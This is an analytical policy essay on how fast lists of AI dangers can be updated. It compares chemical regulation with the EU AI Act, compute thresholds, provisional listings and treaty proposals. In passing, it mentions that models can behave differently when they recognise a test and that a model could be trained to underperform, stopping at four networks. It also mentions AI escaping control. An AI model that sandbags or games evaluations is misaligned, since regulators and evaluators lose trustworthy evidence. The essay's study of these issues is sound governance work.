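Hacking is a recent example of a dangerous AI capability that was already listed when it improved sharply. Willison (2026) recalls in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and said its cybersecurity abilities made it too dangerous to release. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that in June, 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Defenders were using AI to find many of these flaws, but attackers can use the same ability. OpenAI had tracked cyberattacks as a category since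 December 2023 and the EU's Code of Practice had covered them since July 2025, so nobody needed to add an entry. It mattered instead whether someone tested the model and what the developer had to do about the result.

Compute thresholds go out of date as training compute grows. If training compute has kept growing at five times a year, it has increased about 43-fold since the AI Act entered into force in August 2024, while the EU threshold has not changed. In the nine months a delegated act takes, compute would grow only 3.3-fold. The threshold has therefore fallen behind mostly because the Commission has not started the procedure, though it may have good reasons to leave the threshold where it is.

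Company frameworks give one estimate of how often new kinds of danger appear. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. The four risks in the Code of Practice, published 19 months later, are nearly the same. Over those 19 months, the time horizon of leading models grew about 11-fold on Mozilla's trend. The clearest addition to company frameworks in that period was AI that speeds up AI research, which was arguably already part of autonomy. Anthropic's new threshold for helping a state's weapons programme covered a higher level of an existing danger.

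The AI Act gives another estimate. Most of the uses that people suggested in the first review, such as tenant screening and debt collection, are old business practices for which companies already used software when the Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. Nudification apps date from 2019. These were omissions from the original list, and a faster-moving technology did not cause them. A generous count of the dangers that were new or took on a new character after the proposal would include general-purpose models, companion chatbots with a mass audience and AI-generated political disinformation. That makes three in under six years. (Parliament and the Council added rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act.)

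Both estimates suggest that roughly one new kind of danger appears every two years. The average number of dangers waiting to be listed at any time equals the rate at which they appear multiplied by the average time each one waits (Little's law, a standard result from queueing theory).

| Average wait | Example | New kinds waiting, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | Undisputed delegated act that starts immediately | 0.4 |
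| 4 years | Stockholm median procedural lag | 2 |
| 7½ years | Nudification apps, from the first notorious app to a binding ban | 3.75 |

A nine-month procedure could keep up with new kinds of danger if officials started it promptly. In the nudification case, which is only one example, the procedure took four and a half months, or 5% of the total wait.

These estimates could easily be too low. Researchers can only count dangers that somebody has recognised, and a heading as broad as "loss of control" can cover many problems without anyone adding an entry. The companies also chose most of the categories themselves. If AI begins to make discoveries in many more fields, new kinds of danger may appear faster than they did between 2021 and 2026.

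A missing entry also becomes more harmful as AI capability rises. If political disinformation, for example, is not on the list when an update procedure starts, the tools for producing it may become more persuasive, cheaper and more widespread over the next nine months, and the rules will not cover them. A slow procedure can therefore do more damage in AI than in chemicals, even if it leaves the same number of dangers unlisted.

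### Where the chemical comparison breaks down

Few publications compare chemical regulation with AI regulation. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, a thought experiment from 2020, applies the REACH principle of "no data, no market" to AI. Companies would register systems for certain uses, such as facial recognition, test them by agreed methods, and share data and costs. Smakman and Davies (2024), in *New rules?*, look more broadly for lessons for AI regulation in how governments oversee other high-tech sectors. No published work appears to compare how long chemical and AI lists take to change.

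AI models can be tested much faster than chemicals, so the comparison with chemicals is too pessimistic on this point. A standard cancer study in rats lasts two years, and DuPont reported tumours from GenX four years after the EPA had allowed it to make the chemical. METR says one of its evaluations typically takes at least one to two weeks, including about 1,000 runs and a check for cheating. Regulators could therefore have evidence of a capability within weeks of getting access to a model. They may still lack evidence of harm, which depends on what people do with the model, so faster testing helps a list of dangerous capabilities more than a list of risky uses.

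Access to evidence is a serious limit, though. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, although METR could still publish its main conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that might help other developers. That is a reasonable commercial concern, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check how METR reached its conclusions. By contrast, a toxicologist with a sample of a chemical can repeat someone else's experiment without the manufacturer's help.

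Frontier AI should also be easier to regulate because it has few leading developers. A regulator can contact two companies that together released 14 flagship models in nine months, whereas the PFAS consultation drew more than 5,600 comments from companies and other interested parties. This advantage does not apply to Annex III, because thousands of employers, schools and banks may use the systems it lists. A few very large developers may also lobby more effectively than an industry spread across many companies.

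Bisphenol A still acts like oestrogen, as it did in 1936, because a molecule does not change. But an AI model's abilities can change when its developer updates it, connects it to new tools or lets it reason for longer, and a user can sometimes get around its safeguards. Part of this problem is recognised in the 2020 thought experiment, which says that shared data and models might become less useful over time. Evidence about a particular model can therefore go out of date during a procedure that would be fast enough for a chemical.

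The same flexibility lets AI developers improve a withdrawn model's safeguards and put it back on the market. Anthropic restored Fable 5 and Mythos 5 less than three weeks after the US government had forced their withdrawal. Chemical makers lack this option, because a company can't make PFOA break down faster without turning it into a different chemical.

That option depends on the developer keeping control of the weights, because nobody can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded it. Chemical pollution can also be irreversible, as with the PFAS that will stay in soil and water for a very long time. But ending PFAS production stops the amount from growing, whereas anyone with a copy of a model's weights can make more copies at almost no cost.

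The lag between closed and open models is therefore a more useful deadline than the doubling time. If a closed model shows a new danger today, an open-weight model may match its general ability in three or four months and its hacking ability in six or seven. A delegated act started today would take about nine months. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and by 4 November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which had a higher general score in Raschka's figures. That score does not mean Kimi was as good at hacking, but if it had been, the Commerce Department could not have shut it off by sending a letter.

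## Ways to make lists faster and what they cost

Legislators have six main ways to speed up updates to a list. Provisional listings and deadlines for objections mostly shorten the procedure, which took less time than the recognition lag in every case where both could be dated. The other four can also shorten the recognition lag, but they somewhat reduce control over what ends up on the list.

| Design | Lag it mainly shortens | Existing example |
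|---|---|---|
| Provisional listing | Procedural | US temporary drug scheduling |
| Criteria that apply by themselves | Recognition and procedural | Compute thresholds for new models |
| Broad entry with exemptions on application | Recognition, for new variants | EU pesticide approvals |
| Proposals that take effect unless rejected | Procedural | Global ship safety rules |
| Standing expert body | Recognition | The AI Act's scientific panel |
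| Indexed threshold | All three, but only for numbers | The US rule on model weights, rescinded in 2025 |

### Provisional listing

One way to update a list faster is to let an official add an item immediately and have the entry lapse on a set date unless a higher authority confirms it. The DEA's temporary drug bans work roughly this way. Under Article 129 of REACH, a national government can restrict a chemical in an emergency, and the Commission then has 60 days to authorise the measure or make the government withdraw it. Some EU laws have an urgency procedure in which a delegated act applies immediately and stays in force unless Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act has no such procedure for Annex III.

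But temporary measures tend to last. Congress extended the fentanyl order ten times while much of the evidence was still missing. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from July 2026, has sensible safeguards against this. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the Commerce Secretary could restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk for 45 days on a preliminary finding, or for 90 days on a full one. Renewing a full order would require a new finding. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing if the developer asked for one.

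With a fixed expiry date, everyone also knows when to lobby. Finke (2026) makes this point about treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, and adds that developers who expect a limit to lapse will use the time beforehand to prepare for a burst of growth.

### Criteria that apply by themselves

A law can describe a dangerous property and apply its duties to anything that has it. EU cosmetics law, for example, bans ingredients that the EU has classified as causing cancer, damaging genes or harming reproduction, with narrow exceptions. This rule made TPO, a chemical in gel nail polish, illegal in cosmetics in September 2025.

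A bill that Sen. Warner's office (2026) published in July applies the idea to AI capabilities. It defines a frontier model as one that shows, or could be modified to show, "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to national security, the economy or public health. The definition contains no compute figure, so it can't go out of date as training gets cheaper.

But a developer can't tell from those words whether its model qualifies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives a discouraging precedent. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, the definition of a reportable incident is still not settled. An agency could make the Warner definition precise by publishing tests, but having to update them would bring back some of the procedural lag.

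Self-applying criteria do have the advantage of classifying each system individually. Ebers counts the lack of case-by-case classification among the AI Act's main faults.

### Broad entries with exemptions on application

EU pesticide law bans every active ingredient that the EU has not approved, and a company that wants approval must supply the evidence. A newly invented pesticide starts out banned, so there is no recognition lag.

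The closest AI equivalent is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with current methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need permission and could use only methods on an approved list. An international technical body could make exceptions for fields such as medicine and self-driving cars.

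A broad entry covers many harmless things and can overwhelm the regulator with applications. ECHA's staff already struggle when a single substance has many uses. Defenders of broad entries can reply that the applicant usually knows most about the product and should pay to prove its case, and that regulators can exempt obviously safe groups in advance. Applicants' incentives depend heavily on what happens while an application is pending. Delay helps the applicant under REACH authorisation, whereas a new pesticide stays off the market, so its maker has a strong reason to submit good evidence early.

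### Proposals that take effect unless someone rejects them

Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, two thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it entered into force. Governments agreed on several sets of amendments in the following years, but too few formally accepted them. Under the 1974 version, most technical amendments take effect on a set date unless more than a third of the parties, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, object.

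Letting a proposal take effect unless it is rejected by a deadline works well against neglect but does little against determined opposition. If the Commission had faced such a deadline after ECHA recommended bisphenol A for the authorisation list in 2019, it would have had to reject the proposal openly or let it through. Chrysotile asbestos, however, would still be unlisted under the Rotterdam Convention, because the producer countries would object in time.

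Governments with small ministries may also be bound by rules that nobody there has read. A long objection period helps, but it slows updates somewhat.

A deadline can also favour the company. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal under which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would have to test models before release, but developers could go ahead if CAISI did not finish in time. Whether a model was tested before release would then depend on CAISI's staffing. Legislators who set a deadline should therefore decide who bears the consequences if the agency is slow.

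### A standing expert body

In most cases with a long recognition lag, many people knew about the danger but nobody had a duty to propose a listing. A permanent body of experts could have that duty. The AI Act's scientific panel can alert the Commission about individual general-purpose models, but it has no formal right to propose a new high-risk use. The FRONTIER Act would go further for emergencies. It would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside verifier, and a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

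Letting experts make the final decision is harder to justify. Finke points out that an expert council might weigh dangers such as mass unemployment and an AI system escaping control differently from the governments that appointed it. Governments would see a binding council as a loss of sovereignty and might refuse to join. Finke suggests asking experts narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a specific safety problem.

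Another option is to let the expert panel propose additions to Annex III and require the Commission to publish a reasoned answer within three months. Elected politicians would still make the decision, but they could no longer avoid making it.

### Thresholds indexed to a published measure

An indexed threshold moves with some measured quantity, as many pensions do with prices. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, looked at a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far:

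Threshold = compute of the largest training run ÷ 10

"Trends in Frontier AI Model Count: A Forecast to 2028" projects that a threshold indexed to the largest training run to date would catch about 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The EU's fixed threshold would catch more new models each year than the year before. A regulator could plan its staffing more easily around the indexed threshold because the yearly count would be steadier.

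The index measures how a model's training compute compares with the largest run, not how dangerous the model is. Suppose the largest run uses 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so the threshold is 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP is covered. If the largest run grows fivefold the next year, the threshold rises to 2.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and the same model is no longer covered, although its capabilities haven't changed. Legislators could prevent this by keeping a model on the list once it has qualified, but a new model trained with the same amount of compute would still not be covered.

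Developers also need to know the threshold, but they often can't calculate it because their rivals keep their training compute secret. An agency would probably have to collect the compute figures and publish a threshold once a year.

### A specimen entry

Suppose legislators want to list models that can hack into well-defended computer networks on their own. A self-applying entry might read:

> A model is listed from the day it takes control of at least 5 of the 20 networks in the agency's current test without human help. Its developer must run the test before release and every three months after that.

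A provisional entry might read:

> The director may list a model for 90 days on credible evidence that it can break into a defended network without human help. The listing lapses unless the board hears the developer and confirms it by majority vote.

The table runs both entries through an imagined year with two invented models, Harrier and Kestrel.

| Date | Event | Self-applying entry | Provisional entry |
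|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Harrier can take 4 of the 20 networks; its developer releases it | Not listed | Not listed |
| 2 May | Outside researchers give Harrier better tools, and it takes 9 | Still not listed | The director reviews the evidence |
| 12 May | The director finds the evidence credible | Still not listed | Harrier listed until 10 August |
| 1 June | The developer's next test is due, and Harrier takes 9 | Harrier listed | No change |
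| 3 August | The board hears the developer and votes | No change | Listing confirmed |
| 20 September | A rival finishes Kestrel, which can take 7 | Kestrel listed before release | Not listed, because nobody outside the company knows |
| 1 October | The rival releases Kestrel | Duties already apply | Not listed |
| 25 October | The director has enough evidence on Kestrel | No change | Kestrel listed for 90 days |

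The provisional entry applies to Harrier 20 days sooner than the self-applying entry, because the director can act on anyone's evidence without waiting for a scheduled test. But it applies to Kestrel 24 days after release, while the self-applying entry applies before release. If Kestrel's weights were free to download, that 24-day delay would matter more than anything the board decided later.

Each entry also has a weakness that the timeline doesn't show. A developer could train Harrier to stop at four networks, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The provisional entry depends on a director willing to act against a powerful company. If most new models could take all 20 networks by December, the agency would still have to update the test to make it harder.

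### Limits on delegation in the EU

Under Article 290 of the EU's governing treaty, only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law. In a 2012 case about surveillance of sea borders, the Court of Justice treated rules as essential if they require political choices between conflicting interests, or if they interfere with fundamental rights so seriously that the legislature must be involved. Letting the Commission add new bans to the AI Act by delegated act would therefore probably breach Article 290. Letting it add a high-risk use within one of the eight existing areas is legally safer, because the legislature has already made the main choice.

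EU agencies can have less discretion than the Commission. In *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not broad discretion. It applied the principle less strictly in 2014, when it upheld the power of the EU's securities regulator, ESMA, to restrict short selling in emergencies. The law set precise conditions, and the restrictions expire after three months unless ESMA renews them. An EU agency could therefore probably run a provisional AI list with narrow criteria, but it could not decide for itself which social harms warrant a list.

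### Limits on delegation in the US

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if Congress gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Courts have treated this requirement as easy to meet. The Supreme Court upheld temporary drug scheduling on this basis in 1991 and a telecoms subsidy scheme in 2025.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) ended federal courts' 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Courts must now choose the best reading themselves, which limits what agencies can do by interpretation. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term, so a clause that lets an official change a threshold by regulation is much safer than relying on the agency to read an old entry as covering a new technology. Without such a clause, judges would decide what "high levels of performance" means in the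 Warner bill.

Congress also can't copy the EU's delegated act, under which the European Parliament can veto an addition to Annex III on its own. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without passing a law and sending it to the president, so the House of Representatives could not veto an addition to an American list by itself.

International lists face a further obstacle in the United States. A federal appeals court held in 2006 that later decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, were not enforceable US law. American companies would have to comply with an AI threshold lowered by an international official only if Congress had authorised an agency to adopt the change.

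### Fair notice

People must be able to find out what the rules are if they can be penalized for breaking them. In 2005, security staff in Vienna refused to let Gottfried Heinrich fly with tennis rackets in the cabin. The EU had not published the annex that listed the banned items, so the Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that it could not bind individuals. In 2012, the US Supreme Court set aside penalties against two television networks because the regulator had changed its indecency policy after the broadcasts.

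These cases make a secret threshold, such as the one in the unpublished US framework for reviewing models, hard to enforce with fines. They also set a minimum effect lag for general entries, since companies need time to read a new rule. An order to a named company can apply sooner because the company receives it directly.

### What recent treaty and statute proposals say

Recent proposals differ a good deal in who can change the list and who can stop a change.

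| Proposal | Who makes the change | Who must agree | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement, November 2025 | International technical body | Either the US or China can veto | Emergency changes apply at once, for 30 days |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, September 2025 | US Secretary of Energy | Congress, by a joint resolution that becomes law | No deadline |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | Under Secretary of Commerce | Nobody else, after public comment | Review at least every two years; at least 180 days before a change applies |

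*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leaves most details to annexes and describes many of its numbers as guesses. Article XIV would let a technical secretariat change definitions with a majority vote of an executive council. Article IV would require a two-thirds vote for exceptions to the training limits.

The MIRI agreement would use vetoes instead of majority votes. Its council would start with only the United States and China, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says it might never add others. Scher and colleagues argue that keeping the number of decision-makers small makes the agreement more flexible. It would be more flexible than the Rotterdam Convention, where any party can block a listing. But these two countries have the largest AI industries, and either could let an emergency change lapse after 30 days by withholding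 its approval. Changes to the main text would need consensus, and a conference would review the whole agreement every three years.

To leave the agreement, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender its large AI chip clusters. Finke prefers four months, about the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outsider began to catch up. Finke also wants the limits to last for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. *New AI safety treaty paper out* instead proposes letting a network of AI safety institutes pause development above a compute threshold if they find the risks unacceptable, which would make the exact threshold less important.

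The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to take part in government testing. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to pass it into law, so updates would be barely faster than with no update clause. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it, which would at least force a debate.

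The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary change the compute threshold more quickly, but only to raise it. The Under Secretary must consider advances in algorithms and hardware, even though these let smaller models do more, which is a reason to lower the threshold. The clause would help companies that the law covers unnecessarily, but it would not extend the law to a small, dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

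Two stronger bills appeared in the first days of December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI make companies set and keep limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. If that worked, every list would have more time to catch up. The Commerce Secretary could order a halt almost immediately, but most of the SAFE Act's other provisions would start after 18 months. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 5.5 months, it would grow almost tenfold in that time.

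### The cost of frequent changes

Many businesses would rather have a stable list that is slightly wrong than an accurate one that keeps changing. Each change means rechecking products, rewriting contracts and retraining staff, and small companies have fewer sales to spread the cost over. Investors may also hold back if they can't tell what will be legal in two years. Relaxing a rule can also hurt companies. When the EU postponed its high-risk duties by 16 months, companies that had prepared early lost some of the benefit of their spending.

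This is a good argument against constant small revisions, but a weaker one for slow revisions. A company also faces uncertainty if it builds a factory around a chemical like GenX and regulators list the chemical ten years later. Governments can decide quickly and still bring changes into force in batches. The UK, for instance, has used two dates a year, 6 April and 1 October, for many new business rules. Emergencies would need an exception, and a list that only triggers paperwork could change more often than one that triggers a ban.

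### General duties instead of lists

A more radical view is that governments should not list dangers at all. A company that must take reasonable care has to deal with a new danger as soon as it becomes foreseeable, without waiting for anyone to add it to a list. The draft statute *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025) combines transparency with the common law, the rules judges develop case by case. It would also create a three-year national "learning period" to avoid a patchwork of precautionary regulations.

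DuPont's use of PFOA is a fair test of this view, because American companies already had a duty of care throughout the decades in which DuPont used it. In 2017, after the eight-company phase-out was complete, DuPont and Chemours agreed to pay about $671 million to settle some 3,550 claims from people who lived near a factory in West Virginia. The duty eventually led to compensation, which a listing would not have done, but it did not stop the pollution in time. Courts need an injured person who can show what caused the harm, and that can take as long as persuading a regulator.

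US workplace safety law gives employers a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The safety agency, OSHA, also writes standards for particular dangers. GAO found in 2012 that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to produce a new standard. In the meantime, inspectors can use the general duty to act on dangers such as extreme heat, although they have to prove each case.

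AI developers could face the same combination, with a general duty covering whatever the list has missed. That duty would be least reliable for the worst dangers. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, the damage could exceed everything its developer owned, so the threat of a lawsuit would give the company too little reason to be careful.
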